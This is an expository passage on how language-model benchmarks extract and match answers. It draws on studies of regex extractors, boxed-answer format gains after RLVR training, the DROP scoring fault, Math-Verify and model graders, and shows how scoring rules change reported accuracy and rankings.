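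The study uses this cascade only when its model extractor fails. Wang and colleagues first send the response to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions to return one option letter or the word NONE. This model can recognize an answer that states or paraphrases an option without giving its letter, which no letter pattern can do. The paper gives two accounts of what happens after NONE, one in which the harness drops the response and another in which it tries the regexes. For BBQ, a test of social bias, the harness tries the regexes first and runs the model extractor only if they find nothing.

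Using only regexes could have made the study score web and API responses differently. The researchers converted web responses to plain text before scoring, but API responses arrived as raw text, which can contain Markdown. If a model gave the same answer as a bold letter in both conditions, the regex cascade would find it in the web response but miss it in the API response. The model extractor makes this much less of a concern.

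The first author also checked 1,280 responses by hand and disagreed with the extraction pipeline on 17 (1.3%), ten of them on TruthfulQA. Apart from a random sample of 100 responses on one benchmark, the check covered only responses that the pipeline had marked wrong or unreadable, so it could find right answers that the pipeline had missed but not wrong answers that had received credit.

### Which match counts

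A response that includes reasoning usually mentions several possible answers, so the extractor needs a rule for choosing among them. Taking the first match suits a model that answers before explaining, while taking the last suits one that reasons first. Taking the last match can fail if the model adds a remark after its answer. In "Answer: A. Many people give the wrong answer because they forget the banks", the fallback pattern matches the "A" and then, again, the "b" in "because", so the last match gives B.

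Numerical answers raise the same problem, because a worked solution contains many numbers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the size of this problem on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with numerical answers. He generated one response from Qwen3-8B to each of the 1,319 test questions and applied three extraction rules to the same text. One rule looks for the four hash signs that precede the final answer in the dataset's own solutions.

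| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number anywhere in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after the marker `####` | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| "Answer is", "final answer" or an equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The spread is 35.78 points, all of it due to the extraction rule.

The marker rule missed some responses whose final value did not follow the marker, and the last-number rule recovered some of them. The third rule's patterns also matched intermediate steps, so a rule like this can return 9 from a solution that runs "12 − 3 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18". The third rule ends with the same last-number step that scored 90.37% by itself, so its net loss of 472 correct answers must come from the earlier patterns, which matched the wrong text and stopped the program from reaching that step.

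The third rule's extraction rate was probably also close to 100%, because its last step accepts any number, yet it scored more than 35 points below the simplest rule. A high extraction rate shows only that the extractor returned something, so someone still has to check whether it returned the model's final answer.

Verma did not compare the rules with hand-labelled answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether 90.37% or 87.87% is closer to the truth. The last-number rule can mark a right answer wrong, for example when a model gives the daily wage asked for and then also states the weekly total. It can also mark a wrong answer right if a number in a closing remark happens to match the key. The book describes the three rules in words but doesn't include their code, so other researchers can repeat the comparison only approximately.

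### From reading errors to a score

A simple formula connects these mistakes to the final percentage. Let a be the share of responses that state the right answer. Let r be the probability that the harness reads a right answer as right, and f the probability that it reads a wrong one as right. Responses that state no answer belong with the wrong ones. If unreadable responses count as wrong,

measured accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·f

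Suppose that 80% of a model's responses state the right answer, that the harness recognizes 85% of those, and that it gives credit to 2% of the others. The measured accuracy is

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.684

or 68.4%, so the scoring error is −11.6 points. The misses cost 12 points, and the false credit gives back only 0.4.

On a four-option multiple-choice test, an extractor that misreads a wrong answer and returns one of the other three letters at random will return the key a third of the time. Misreading 6% of the wrong answers this way gives f = 0.02. With free numerical answers, a misread number rarely equals the key, so f is usually close to zero.

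The same extractor can also overstate a weak model's score. If only 5% of the responses state the right answer, the formula gives 6.15%. With these values of r and f, the two kinds of error cancel out when about 12% of the responses are right, and below that level false credit outweighs the misses. A model that answered every question correctly would score 85%.

If r and f are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by r − f. In the example this factor is 0.83, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.3 and the ranking stays the same. If r differs, the harness can produce a gap between equally accurate models. Suppose a second model also gets 80% right, but writes its answers so that the harness recognizes 99% of the right ones. It would score 79.6%, which is 11.2 points higher than the first model.

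An evaluator who has estimated r and f by reading a sample of responses can solve the formula for a:

a = (measured accuracy − f) / (r − f)

The estimate must come from the same model and benchmark, since both probabilities depend on how the model writes. The sample must also include responses that the harness marked correct, because f cannot be estimated without them.

### The denominator rule

The choice between counting unreadable responses as wrong and dropping them can also decide which of two models scores higher. Suppose models X and Y each answer 100 four-option questions. X has 70 correct, 25 wrong and 5 unreadable responses. Y has 66 correct, 14 wrong and 20 unreadable responses.

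| Treatment of unreadable responses | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Drop them from the total | 73.7% | 82.5% |
| Replace each with a random guess (expected score) | 71.3% | 71.0% |

X leads by 4 points under the first rule and trails by almost 9 under the second. Replacing each unreadable response with a random guess adds an average of a quarter of a point per response here, which nearly closes the gap. Guessing also gives the model credit for answers it never stated.

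None of these rules can determine what answers are in the responses the extractor couldn't read. If it read all the others correctly, X's true score is between 70% and 75%, and Y's is between 66% and 86%. These ranges overlap, so someone has to read the remaining 25 responses to find out which model did better.

Dropping unreadable responses assumes that the model would have done as well on those questions as on the rest. That is doubtful if the model tends to ramble, refuse or run out of tokens on hard questions. Dropping them can also leave almost no answers to score. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, one model scored 100% on two valid answers out of 1,000.

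Counting unreadable responses as wrong has a different drawback, since it treats an answer in an unexpected format like a wrong answer. Lyu (2026) nevertheless chose this rule in *Same Answer, New Box*, a study of how training changes a model's answer format, because an extractor allowed to skip questions could raise its accuracy by skipping the hard ones. Wang and colleagues dropped unreadable responses, including refusals. This had little effect on the overall results because only 71 of their 102,048 responses were unreadable.

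### Boxed answers and gains from training

Mathematics models often put their final answer in `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX typesetting command that draws a frame around its contents. An extractor that reads only the last box avoids picking up stray letters and intermediate numbers. But it finds nothing when a model gives its answer in an ordinary sentence instead, so the probability r depends heavily on how often the model boxes its answer.

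Training can change those habits. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. Developers often also test the model on other subjects and treat a higher MMLU score as a sign that what it learned carries over. Lyu measured how much of such a gain comes from the model moving its answers to where the extractor searches for them.

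When given an ARC-Challenge question about a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After training with RLVR, the model ended with the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes credits only the second.

For each pair of a base model and its trained successor, Lyu generated responses and scored the same text twice. The first score came from an extractor copied from public evaluation or training code. The second came from Lyu's own extractor, which accepts a stated answer in a box or in the text and applies the same rules to both models. Subtracting the base model's accuracy from the trained model's gives two gains, g_rep for the copied extractor and g_fix for Lyu's. The format gain is the difference between them, and the format share is its fraction of the reported gain:

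format share = (g_rep − g_fix) / g_rep

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points when scored with the box-only extractors, but only 9.8 points when scored with Lyu's extractor. The other 20.8 points, or 68% of the larger gain, therefore came from changes in answer format.

The main result covers four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. The trained models come from SimpleRL, a family of openly released RLVR models, and three of the four pairs start from a Qwen2.5 base model. Lyu tested them on up to 500 questions each from MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) and ARC-Challenge. Every model answered under two prompts, one that asked for a single letter in a box and one that did not specify a format. Each comparison used one pair of models, one benchmark, one prompt and one copied extractor. Lyu pooled the 46 comparisons that had a clearly positive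 reported gain and in which the fixed extractor could extract an answer from enough of each model's responses.

The average gain in these comparisons was 22.5 points with the copied extractors and 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor. The pooled format share was 82% (95% confidence interval 77.4% to 87.2%). In the error formula, this means training raised r much more than a.

Where the models put their answers supports this explanation. Among the responses that Lyu's extractor could read on these kinds of tests, 26.6% from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% from the trained models. The gap widened, to 34.7% and 81.9%, when Lyu kept only questions on which neither model had reached the token limit, so truncated responses do not explain the difference. On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers, and the box-only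 extractors showed almost no format gain.

Asking for a box lowered the format share only slightly, to 79% from 86% with the other prompt. Of the choices Lyu varied, pooling every comparison with a non-zero reported gain changed the share the most, lowering it from 82% to 75%.

Lyu wrote the extractor that serves as the standard, so it needs an independent check. Two language models each read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the key, the name of the model that wrote them or any extractor's result, and a third settled their disagreements. The format share was 77% when scored by these readings. The readers agreed with Lyu's extractor on 98.6% of the responses in which it had found an answer. They also found an answer where the extractor had found none in about a tenth of all the responses they read. Those extra answers were more often right for the trained models, which explains the lower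 share. No person read the responses, so errors shared by all three readers would go undetected.

The size of the reported gain also depended strongly on the extractor. These are the results for the same 500 pairs of responses from Qwen2.5-7B and its trained successor on ARC-Challenge:

| Source of the extractor | Where it looks | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box only | +30.6 points |
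| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box only | +30.6 points |
| Lyu's own | Box or stated answer | +9.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 point |
| simple-evals | A line of the form "Answer: X" | −1.8 points |

The extractor from simple-evals, a set of OpenAI evaluation scripts, looks for a line specified in its own prompt but not in Lyu's, so it missed the trained models' boxed answers. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor recovered some base-model answers that Lyu's extractor missed, mostly options written out on their own line, so the real improvement on these questions was probably smaller than 9.8 points. Across all 112 combinations of models, benchmark and prompt, the highest and lowest reported gains differed by a median of 15.1 points.

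The 82% mostly describes extractors that look for a box first. The format share was 85% and 83% for the two box-only extractors, and 56% for Qwen2.5-Math's. Lyu chose to use these extractors on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, but the repositories that read boxes first do not do so themselves. The developers of SimpleRL-Zoo, one of the releases, used a script based on the Qwen2.5-Math code for their published results, with a different prompt and sampling settings. Lyu did not reproduce that evaluation, so the 82% can't be subtracted from their numbers.

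Changing the prompt can also affect the result more than switching between Lyu's two main versions does. In a pilot on MMLU, a different system message (the general instructions placed before the user's question) reduced the format share for one pair of models from 86% to 88% under the main prompts to 31%. With that message, Lyu's extractor found no answer in 45% of the base model's responses. Most of the measured gain came from the trained model stating an answer at all, which is a real change in the responses.

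A larger model gave a very different result. Lyu tested Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, another RLVR method, and found a format share of 2.1% over nine comparisons. The confidence interval ran from −18.5% to 19.9%, so there may have been no effect. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked for a box, and the trained model rarely used one either when the prompt didn't ask. Because the two models didn't differ in where they put their answers, box-only extraction could do little to distort the comparison between them. Before generating the responses, Lyu had declared that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The different result could be due to size, the training method or the base model, and one pair of models isn't enough to tell which.

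The same mechanism could still affect published results. Lyu examined 18 recent releases of RLVR and reasoning models, which reported 17 multiple-choice results outside their training subjects. Thirteen of those results were scored by extracting answers from generated text. Lyu did not measure how much of the gains in these results was due to format.

### Format repairs in the IOL-AI Challenge

Extraction problems are not limited to base models or small models. The International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL) is a contest in which school students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from a few examples. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested language models, including some of the strongest available, on the new problems from the 2026 contest.

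Most of the tasks required a list of answers, and the scorer compared each item with the item in the same position in the key. The model was instructed to write one answer per line, without numbering, or to give a JSON list. An extra line at the top, such as "Here are my answers", would shift every answer down one place and could reduce the score for a perfect list to zero. Item labels could also make a correct answer fail an exact comparison.

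The researchers wrote a program to repair such faults and scored the same responses before and after the repairs. The scores combine exact matches with partial credit for overlapping characters, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before repairs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
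| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.3 | 23.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2.5 | 10.6 |

The repairs raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 by about 14 points each and added nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.2 rose from well behind Kimi K2.6 to almost level with it. The paper states that parsing never lowers a score, but its results show a drop of 0.1 for Gemma 4 31B.

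The repairs also changed which models human experts graded. Sánchez and colleagues had members of the IOL jury grade the two frontier models with the highest automatic scores. Before the repairs, the top two were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. After the repairs, Gemini 3.6 Flash took second place, so the jury graded it instead.

The jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 79.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 60.5. Both are closer to the repaired scores than to the originals, which suggests the repairs recovered real answers. The comparison is rough, however, because the jury also graded the models' explanations and gave more weight to harder problems. With only 14 tasks, a fault in one response could also change the total noticeably.

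Repairs to the format can also favour some models, since a program written to fix certain models' mistakes will help those models most. The researchers reduced this risk by tuning theirs on Linguini, an earlier collection of linguistics problems, but they acknowledge that they had to write rules after the fact to fix the format of the frontier models' output.

In the public part of the challenge, 34 of the 46 teams used regexes to extract answers. Competitors had to run their models on one modest graphics processor within 30 minutes. The best entry scored 19.8, more than twice the 9.4 that the organizers' baseline scored with the same 14-billion-parameter model. Better extraction was only one difference, since the leading teams also changed the prompt and how the model generated text.

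Sánchez and colleagues compared runs from the same team with and without particular techniques. Retrying or reformatting an answer was associated with a gain of 1.40 points, and requiring JSON output with a loss of 4.66. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was associated with a loss of 1.55 points, partly because the extra text made extraction harder and used up time. Teams may have changed several things between runs, and the runs involved new responses, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the extractor as the before-and-after comparison does.

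### When nearly every response parses

On many benchmarks, extraction fails much less often. Wang and colleagues obtained a readable answer from 99.9% of the responses they collected from seven commercial chatbot systems, and the rate was at least 98.0% for every system on every benchmark. They found that API scores were 3.4 points higher than web scores on average. Only 71 of more than 100,000 responses were unreadable, far too few to explain that difference.

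Several conditions made this possible. The questions called for short answers, and most of the prompts ended with "Answer:" to invite a letter. On HellaSwag, the researchers added an explicit instruction to answer with a single letter and replaced the runs they had collected without it. A model extractor was also available to interpret answers in other forms, so the result doesn't show that a regex cascade alone would have extracted answers from 99.9% of the responses.

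Even a few unreadable responses can matter when scores are close. On BBQ, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 93.9% through the web interface and 91.5% through the API, one of the few cases in which the web version did better. Answers could be extracted from 98.0% of the web responses and 99.3% of the API responses. The study dropped the unreadable responses. Counting them as wrong could remove about one point of the web version's 2.4-point lead.

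## Matching the answer to the key

A scorer can mark a response wrong even when the extractor has found the correct answer. The key to one problem in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, is 45. Falcon-3 7B solved the problem and ended its response with `Final answer: \( \boxed{45} \)`. The extractor captured everything after the colon, but the matching rule did not treat `\( \boxed{45} \)` as equal to 45. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) use this response to illustrate a type of error that lowered the scores of some of the 36 models they tested by more than 20 points.

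### Rules for comparing answers

Exact match works well when a correct answer has only one form, such as an option letter or the secret string a model must find in a hacking task. Other answers need a more flexible rule, and each of the common ones can fail in its own way. The examples in the table are invented.

| Rule | What it accepts | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A string identical to the key | The key is "2" and "2.00" counts as wrong |
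| Normalization before exact match | Strings that become identical after the program changes them to lower case and removes punctuation and articles | Removing the article "a" turns "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis", so the vaguer answer gets credit |
| Numerical tolerance | Numbers close enough to the key | A tolerance of 1% accepts 1950 for the year 1969 |
| Symbolic equivalence | Expressions that algebra software can reduce to the same form | A model asked to factor x² + 2x + 1 gets credit for repeating the expression |
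| Aliases | Any entry on a list of accepted answers | The list contains "aspirin" but not "acetylsalicylic acid" |
| All-or-nothing scoring | A multi-part answer in which every part matches | Nine correct parts out of ten score 0 |

In the error formula for extractors, a looser matching rule raises r, the share of right answers that the harness recognizes, but can also raise f, the share of wrong answers that get credit.

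All-or-nothing scoring also compounds small matching errors. If the rule accepts each correct part with probability 0.98 and errors are independent, it accepts a perfect ten-part answer with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and marks the other 18% of perfect answers wrong.

### DROP on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2023, Hugging Face added DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard. DROP asks questions about a paragraph of text, and the model has to count, sort or calculate to answer them. One of its metrics is a version of F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Precision, P, is the share of the response's words that also occur in the key, and recall, R, is the share of the key's words that occur in the response:

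F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the key is "Denver Broncos" and the response is "Denver Broncos won by fourteen points", precision is 2/6 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.5.

Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP, and only a few had scores in line with their results on the leaderboard's other benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a blog post about the investigation, follows one response through the scorer. The key was 10. The response started with "10", followed by two line breaks and "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The model had answered correctly and then written another passage, imitating the worked examples in its prompt.

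1. The program split the text into items at spaces and a few other separators. A line break was not one of them, so "10", the line breaks and "Passage:" stayed together as one item.
2. It removed the colon.
3. It rewrote every item that it could read as a number in a standard decimal form. The key became "10.0". The first item of the response contained letters, so the program left it alone.
4. Later steps removed the line breaks, which left "10" and "passage" as separate words.

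The scorer then searched the response for "10.0", found only "10", and gave no credit. Normalization, which should make different spellings of a number equal, had created a mismatch between two identical numbers.

The harness also stopped generation at the first full stop, so an answer of 12.25 was cut off at 12. Zeno's evaluation team, which joined the investigation, found that no model had given a correct decimal answer. Strong models also tended to copy the prompt's format after answering, continuing with a new passage until they reached a full stop. The extra words lowered their precision, so some good models got lower F1 scores than weaker ones.

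To test a partial repair, Hugging Face cut the stored responses at the first line break and re-scored them, and the new scores correlated well with the other benchmarks. But re-scoring could not restore the missing digits of decimal answers. In about 10% of cases, the key was a decimal and the response had the correct digits up to the decimal point. These and other responses that the stop rule or normalization might have spoiled made up more than half of the examples, and they needed new model runs. The leaderboard's full update had already used eight years of processor time, much of it on DROP.

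EleutherAI's harness had followed DROP's official code closely, so the fault was not a copying error. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone developed a better version. GSM8K had a similar stop rule, which ended generation at a colon. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, this unfairly lowered the scores of many models that wrote long answers.

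### Math-Verify

A value such as one half can appear as 1/2, 0.5 or `\frac{1}{2}`. Hugging Face developed Math-Verify to handle this variation by parsing the answer and the key as mathematical expressions and comparing the results. MATH-Hard, the mathematics task on the Open LLM Leaderboard, had been scoring many models unreliably. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company used the tool in February 2025 to re-evaluate all 3,751 models ever submitted to the leaderboard.

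Some scoring problems came from the format of the answers. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, a leaderboard user, SandInTheDunes, asked about a large gap between the mathematics scores of the base and instruction-tuned models, and quoted a claim that the scorer had counted correct answers as invalid. The leaderboard team replied that such instruction-tuned models did not follow the format of the worked examples.

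Scoring with Math-Verify can still produce matching errors. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used it on five mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, where the keys are plain numbers, matching errors lowered most models' scores by less than 2 points. On MATH, where many keys contain fractions, roots or other notation, they lowered the scores of half of the 36 models by more than 20 points. The experiment doesn't separate faults in Math-Verify from faults in how the researchers' code passed strings to it, so these losses are not a general error rate for the tool.

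### CORE-Bench: grading and scaffold

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. The agent answers questions about the results, and the scorer gives credit for a task only if every answer is right.

In late 2025, the benchmark's developers at Princeton reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The score rose to 78% when they switched to Anthropic's Claude Code, and to 95% after they checked the grading by hand and corrected it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in 2026, gives an example of overly strict grading, in which the scorer rejected 96.12 because the answer in the key began with 96.124991.

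Of the 53-point rise, 36 points came from the change of scaffold, which produced new runs in which the agent did better, and 17 came from corrections to the grading, though the whole rise is sometimes described as a repair to the benchmark. The split depends on the order of the changes, because the corrections added 17 points to the runs with Claude Code but might have added more or less to the original runs.

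### Why exact match can make progress look sudden

Suppose that an answer is L tokens long and that the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match gives credit only if all of them are right, which happens with probability

p^L

For an answer of ten tokens:

| Probability of getting each token right | Probability of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
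| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |

Raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24 points to the benchmark score, and raising it from 0.90 to only 0.95 adds another 25. The score hardly changes at lower values of p, since a model with p = 0.6 gets only 0.6% of the answers right. If p improves steadily from one model to the next, the exact-match score can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply.

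This arithmetic is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Its examples included arithmetic tasks on which models scored near zero until they reached a certain size and then improved quickly. If abilities do appear this way, nobody can predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

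Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric could produce the apparent jump in ability as models get larger. They took arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models and replaced exact match with a measure of how many tokens differed from the key. The sharp rise became smooth, even though the outputs were the same. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, one of them exact match.

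Defenders of emergence answer that exact match often measures what people need. A sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong, so a jump in exact-match accuracy can be a real jump in usefulness. Du, Zeng and colleagues raised a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics.

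The p^L argument also can't explain a jump on a test where the answer is a single letter. OLMo-7B-0424's sudden rise on MMLU with lettered options came largely from learning to answer by letter. The argument does show that a steep exact-match curve is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, and that a near-zero score on long answers is equally weak evidence that a model is far from able to do the task.

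### Separating extraction losses from matching losses

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how much each stage contributes to scoring error. They ran 36 open instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks and told the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by their answer. A regex captured the text after those words. They matched this text to the key using exact match for multiple-choice questions, Math-Verify for mathematics, and ROUGE-L, an order-sensitive word-overlap score, for questions about a passage.

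They compared the results with labels from Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a model grader that was given the question, the key and the full response. Eleven people checked a sample of these labels, and 97.5% of their 3,212 judgments agreed with the model's. The table shows how much each stage changed the average score, in points. The first number in each cell is for extraction and the second is for matching.

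| Model | Multiple choice | Questions about a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | −0.9, −22.3 | −4.0, −17.0 | −0.8, −4.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1, −0.1 | −0.1, −18.3 | −29.0, −1.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −0.1, +0.2 | 0.0, −28.7 | −1.1, −9.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −0.5, −23.3 | 0.0, −25.1 | −2.6, −7.7 |

On questions about a passage, Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points even though the regex found an answer in nearly every response. Its answers followed the format but were too wordy for the matching rule. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.3 points on multiple-choice questions, where the key is only a letter, probably because the regex captured the rest of the line. An ending such as "Final answer: B) iron" would then not equal "B". A narrower regex would turn this matching error into a correct answer, so the boundary between extraction and matching depends partly on how the extractor works.

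These losses changed the rankings. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B fell an average of 17.6 places among the 36 models. Gemma-3 4B rose 6.2 places although its own score barely changed, because the rules lowered its competitors' scores.

The parsing-failure rate, the percentage of responses in which the regex found no answer, varied just as widely. GPQA, in the second column, is a set of very difficult science questions.

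| Model | MMLU | GPQA | DROP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-2 135M | 97.6% | 97.8% | 46.1% | 40.6% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3 1B | 9.0% | 36.4% | 53.0% | 28.1% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6% | 25.2% | 7.7% | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 25.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1.6% | 51.1% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 15.8% |

Larger models usually followed the format better, but Llama-3 70B failed to follow it on 92.1% of the MATH problems, compared with 18.5% for the 8B model. Those failures lowered the 70B model's score by 71.5 points. SmolLM-2 135M failed even more often on MMLU but lost only 22.0 points. An unreadable response lowers the score only if its answer is right, and a model this weak is right about as often as a random guesser.

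### Model graders compared with regexes

A model grader can extract the answer for a fixed rule to compare with the key, or it can read the question, the key and the whole response and judge whether the response is correct. The second method replaces both the extractor and the matching rule.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report from the developers of the EuroLLM family of European language models, compares human scores with those from regexes and with the average verdict of three model graders. The developers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and collected responses from three models. They prompted the models to end with "the answer is X". A human annotator judged each of the 1,200 responses against the key.

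| Benchmark | Model | Regex | Model graders | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 84.0% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| MMLU | Qwen-3-32B | 79.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | Gemma-3-27B | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.3-70B | 56.0% | 66.3% | 66.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3-32B | 59.0% | 73.7% | 73.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-3-27B | 59.0% | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.3-70B | 57.0% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
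| GSM8K | Qwen-3-32B | 59.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-3-27B | 82.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| GPQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| GPQA | Qwen-3-32B | 54.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| GPQA | Gemma-3-27B | 46.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |

On average, the regex scores differed from the human scores by 10.7 points, and the graders' scores differed from the human scores by 0.6. On GSM8K, the regexes put Gemma-3-27B 25 points ahead of Llama-3.3-70B, but the human scores were one point apart. The report attributes such errors to formatting, including bold text and boxes, that the regexes could not parse.

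Gemma-3-27B mostly kept to the requested format, and on three of the four benchmarks the regexes gave it exactly the human score. On MMLU-Pro the regexes were more accurate than the model graders, which scored it 2 points too high. The advantage of a model grader therefore depends on how consistently the tested model follows the format. Each row covers 100 questions, so one response changes the score by a point, and the table is too coarse to establish small differences between model graders and people.

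Running a large grader on every response takes a lot of computation. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a much smaller one, with 210 million parameters, that takes the question, key and response and returns the probability that the answer is correct. They call it BERT-as-a-Judge after BERT, an older type of language model that classifies text well but doesn't write it. Training on about a million examples labelled by Nemotron took some 20 hours of processor time, and the grader needs about a fifth of a second per response on a laptop.

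The next table shows how often each method agreed with Nemotron's labels, averaged over the models. CoQA is a set of questions about short passages, and JudgeLM is a family of models trained specifically to grade. The last row is calculated from the models' average accuracy.

| Method | MMLU | CoQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex and matching rule | 88.1% | 67.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 50.2% | 75.2% | 58.7% |
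| Qwen-3 14B | 98.6% | 80.9% | 93.6% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 98.3% | 90.0% | 94.1% |
| JudgeLM 33B | 66.6% | 31.8% | 45.5% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 98.5% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| Marking every answer wrong | 38.0% | 23.5% | 39.8% |

BERT-as-a-Judge did about as well as graders up to 70 times its size. It had an advantage over them, however, because Nemotron produced both the labels it learned from and the labels in the test. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give a formula for converting agreement with Nemotron, A_S, into estimated agreement with people, A_H, where ρ is the rate at which Nemotron agrees with people:

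A_H = (2ρ − 1)·A_S + 1 − ρ

With ρ = 0.975, the small grader's average of 97.7% on multiple-choice questions falls to about 95.3%. The formula assumes the grader is equally likely to agree with Nemotron whether Nemotron is right or wrong.

Using the grader only when the regex finds no answer takes less compute, but raises agreement with the labels much less than using it on every response. On multiple-choice questions, agreement was 88.8% with the regex alone, 90.5% with this fallback, and 97.7% with the grader on every response. On questions about a passage, the figures were 73.0%, 75.2% and 89.2%. The fallback can't correct a matching error or a wrong extraction, because it isn't used when the regex has extracted something.

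### Answer matching without options

A benchmark doesn't need multiple-choice options if a model can judge whether two phrasings mean the same thing. In answer matching, the model under test sees only the question and writes its own answer, which a grader model compares with the key. Chandak, Goel and colleagues proposed this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), after finding that models could often choose the correct option without seeing the question, by using clues in the options. Answer matching agreed with human graders about as closely as the graders agreed with each other, while multiple-choice results agreed with them less.

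The options can make a large difference. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model answered at least two of three paraphrases correctly. Before extra training, GLM4-9B solved only 12.08% of the questions in all four formats. This is another all-or-nothing measure, so it is much stricter than average accuracy.

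Some questions can't be used without their options, which is also a problem for cloze scoring. Liu and colleagues had four language models screen the questions and kept only those that at least three judged to have a unique answer, to make sense without the options and to be suitable for automatic grading. A benchmark converted this way contains only a selected subset of the original questions, so its score is not directly comparable with the original score.

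The open and fill-in-the-blank questions required model graders. A majority vote among GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether each answer was correct. On a sample of 200 responses covering the whole scoring process, the automatic labels matched the majority human label about 95% of the time. Pairs of human annotators agreed 91.9% of the time, so some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from answers that are hard for anyone to grade.

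### Errors of model graders

The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice between a grader and a regex. On CoQA, Gemma-3 12B agreed with the labels 9 points more often than Qwen-3 14B, a model of similar size given the same instructions. JudgeLM 33B did worse than the regex on MMLU even though its developers had trained it to grade. It returns a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted anything above 5 as correct, so a different cut-off might have helped. Letting the general-purpose graders reason before giving a verdict did not improve their accuracy.

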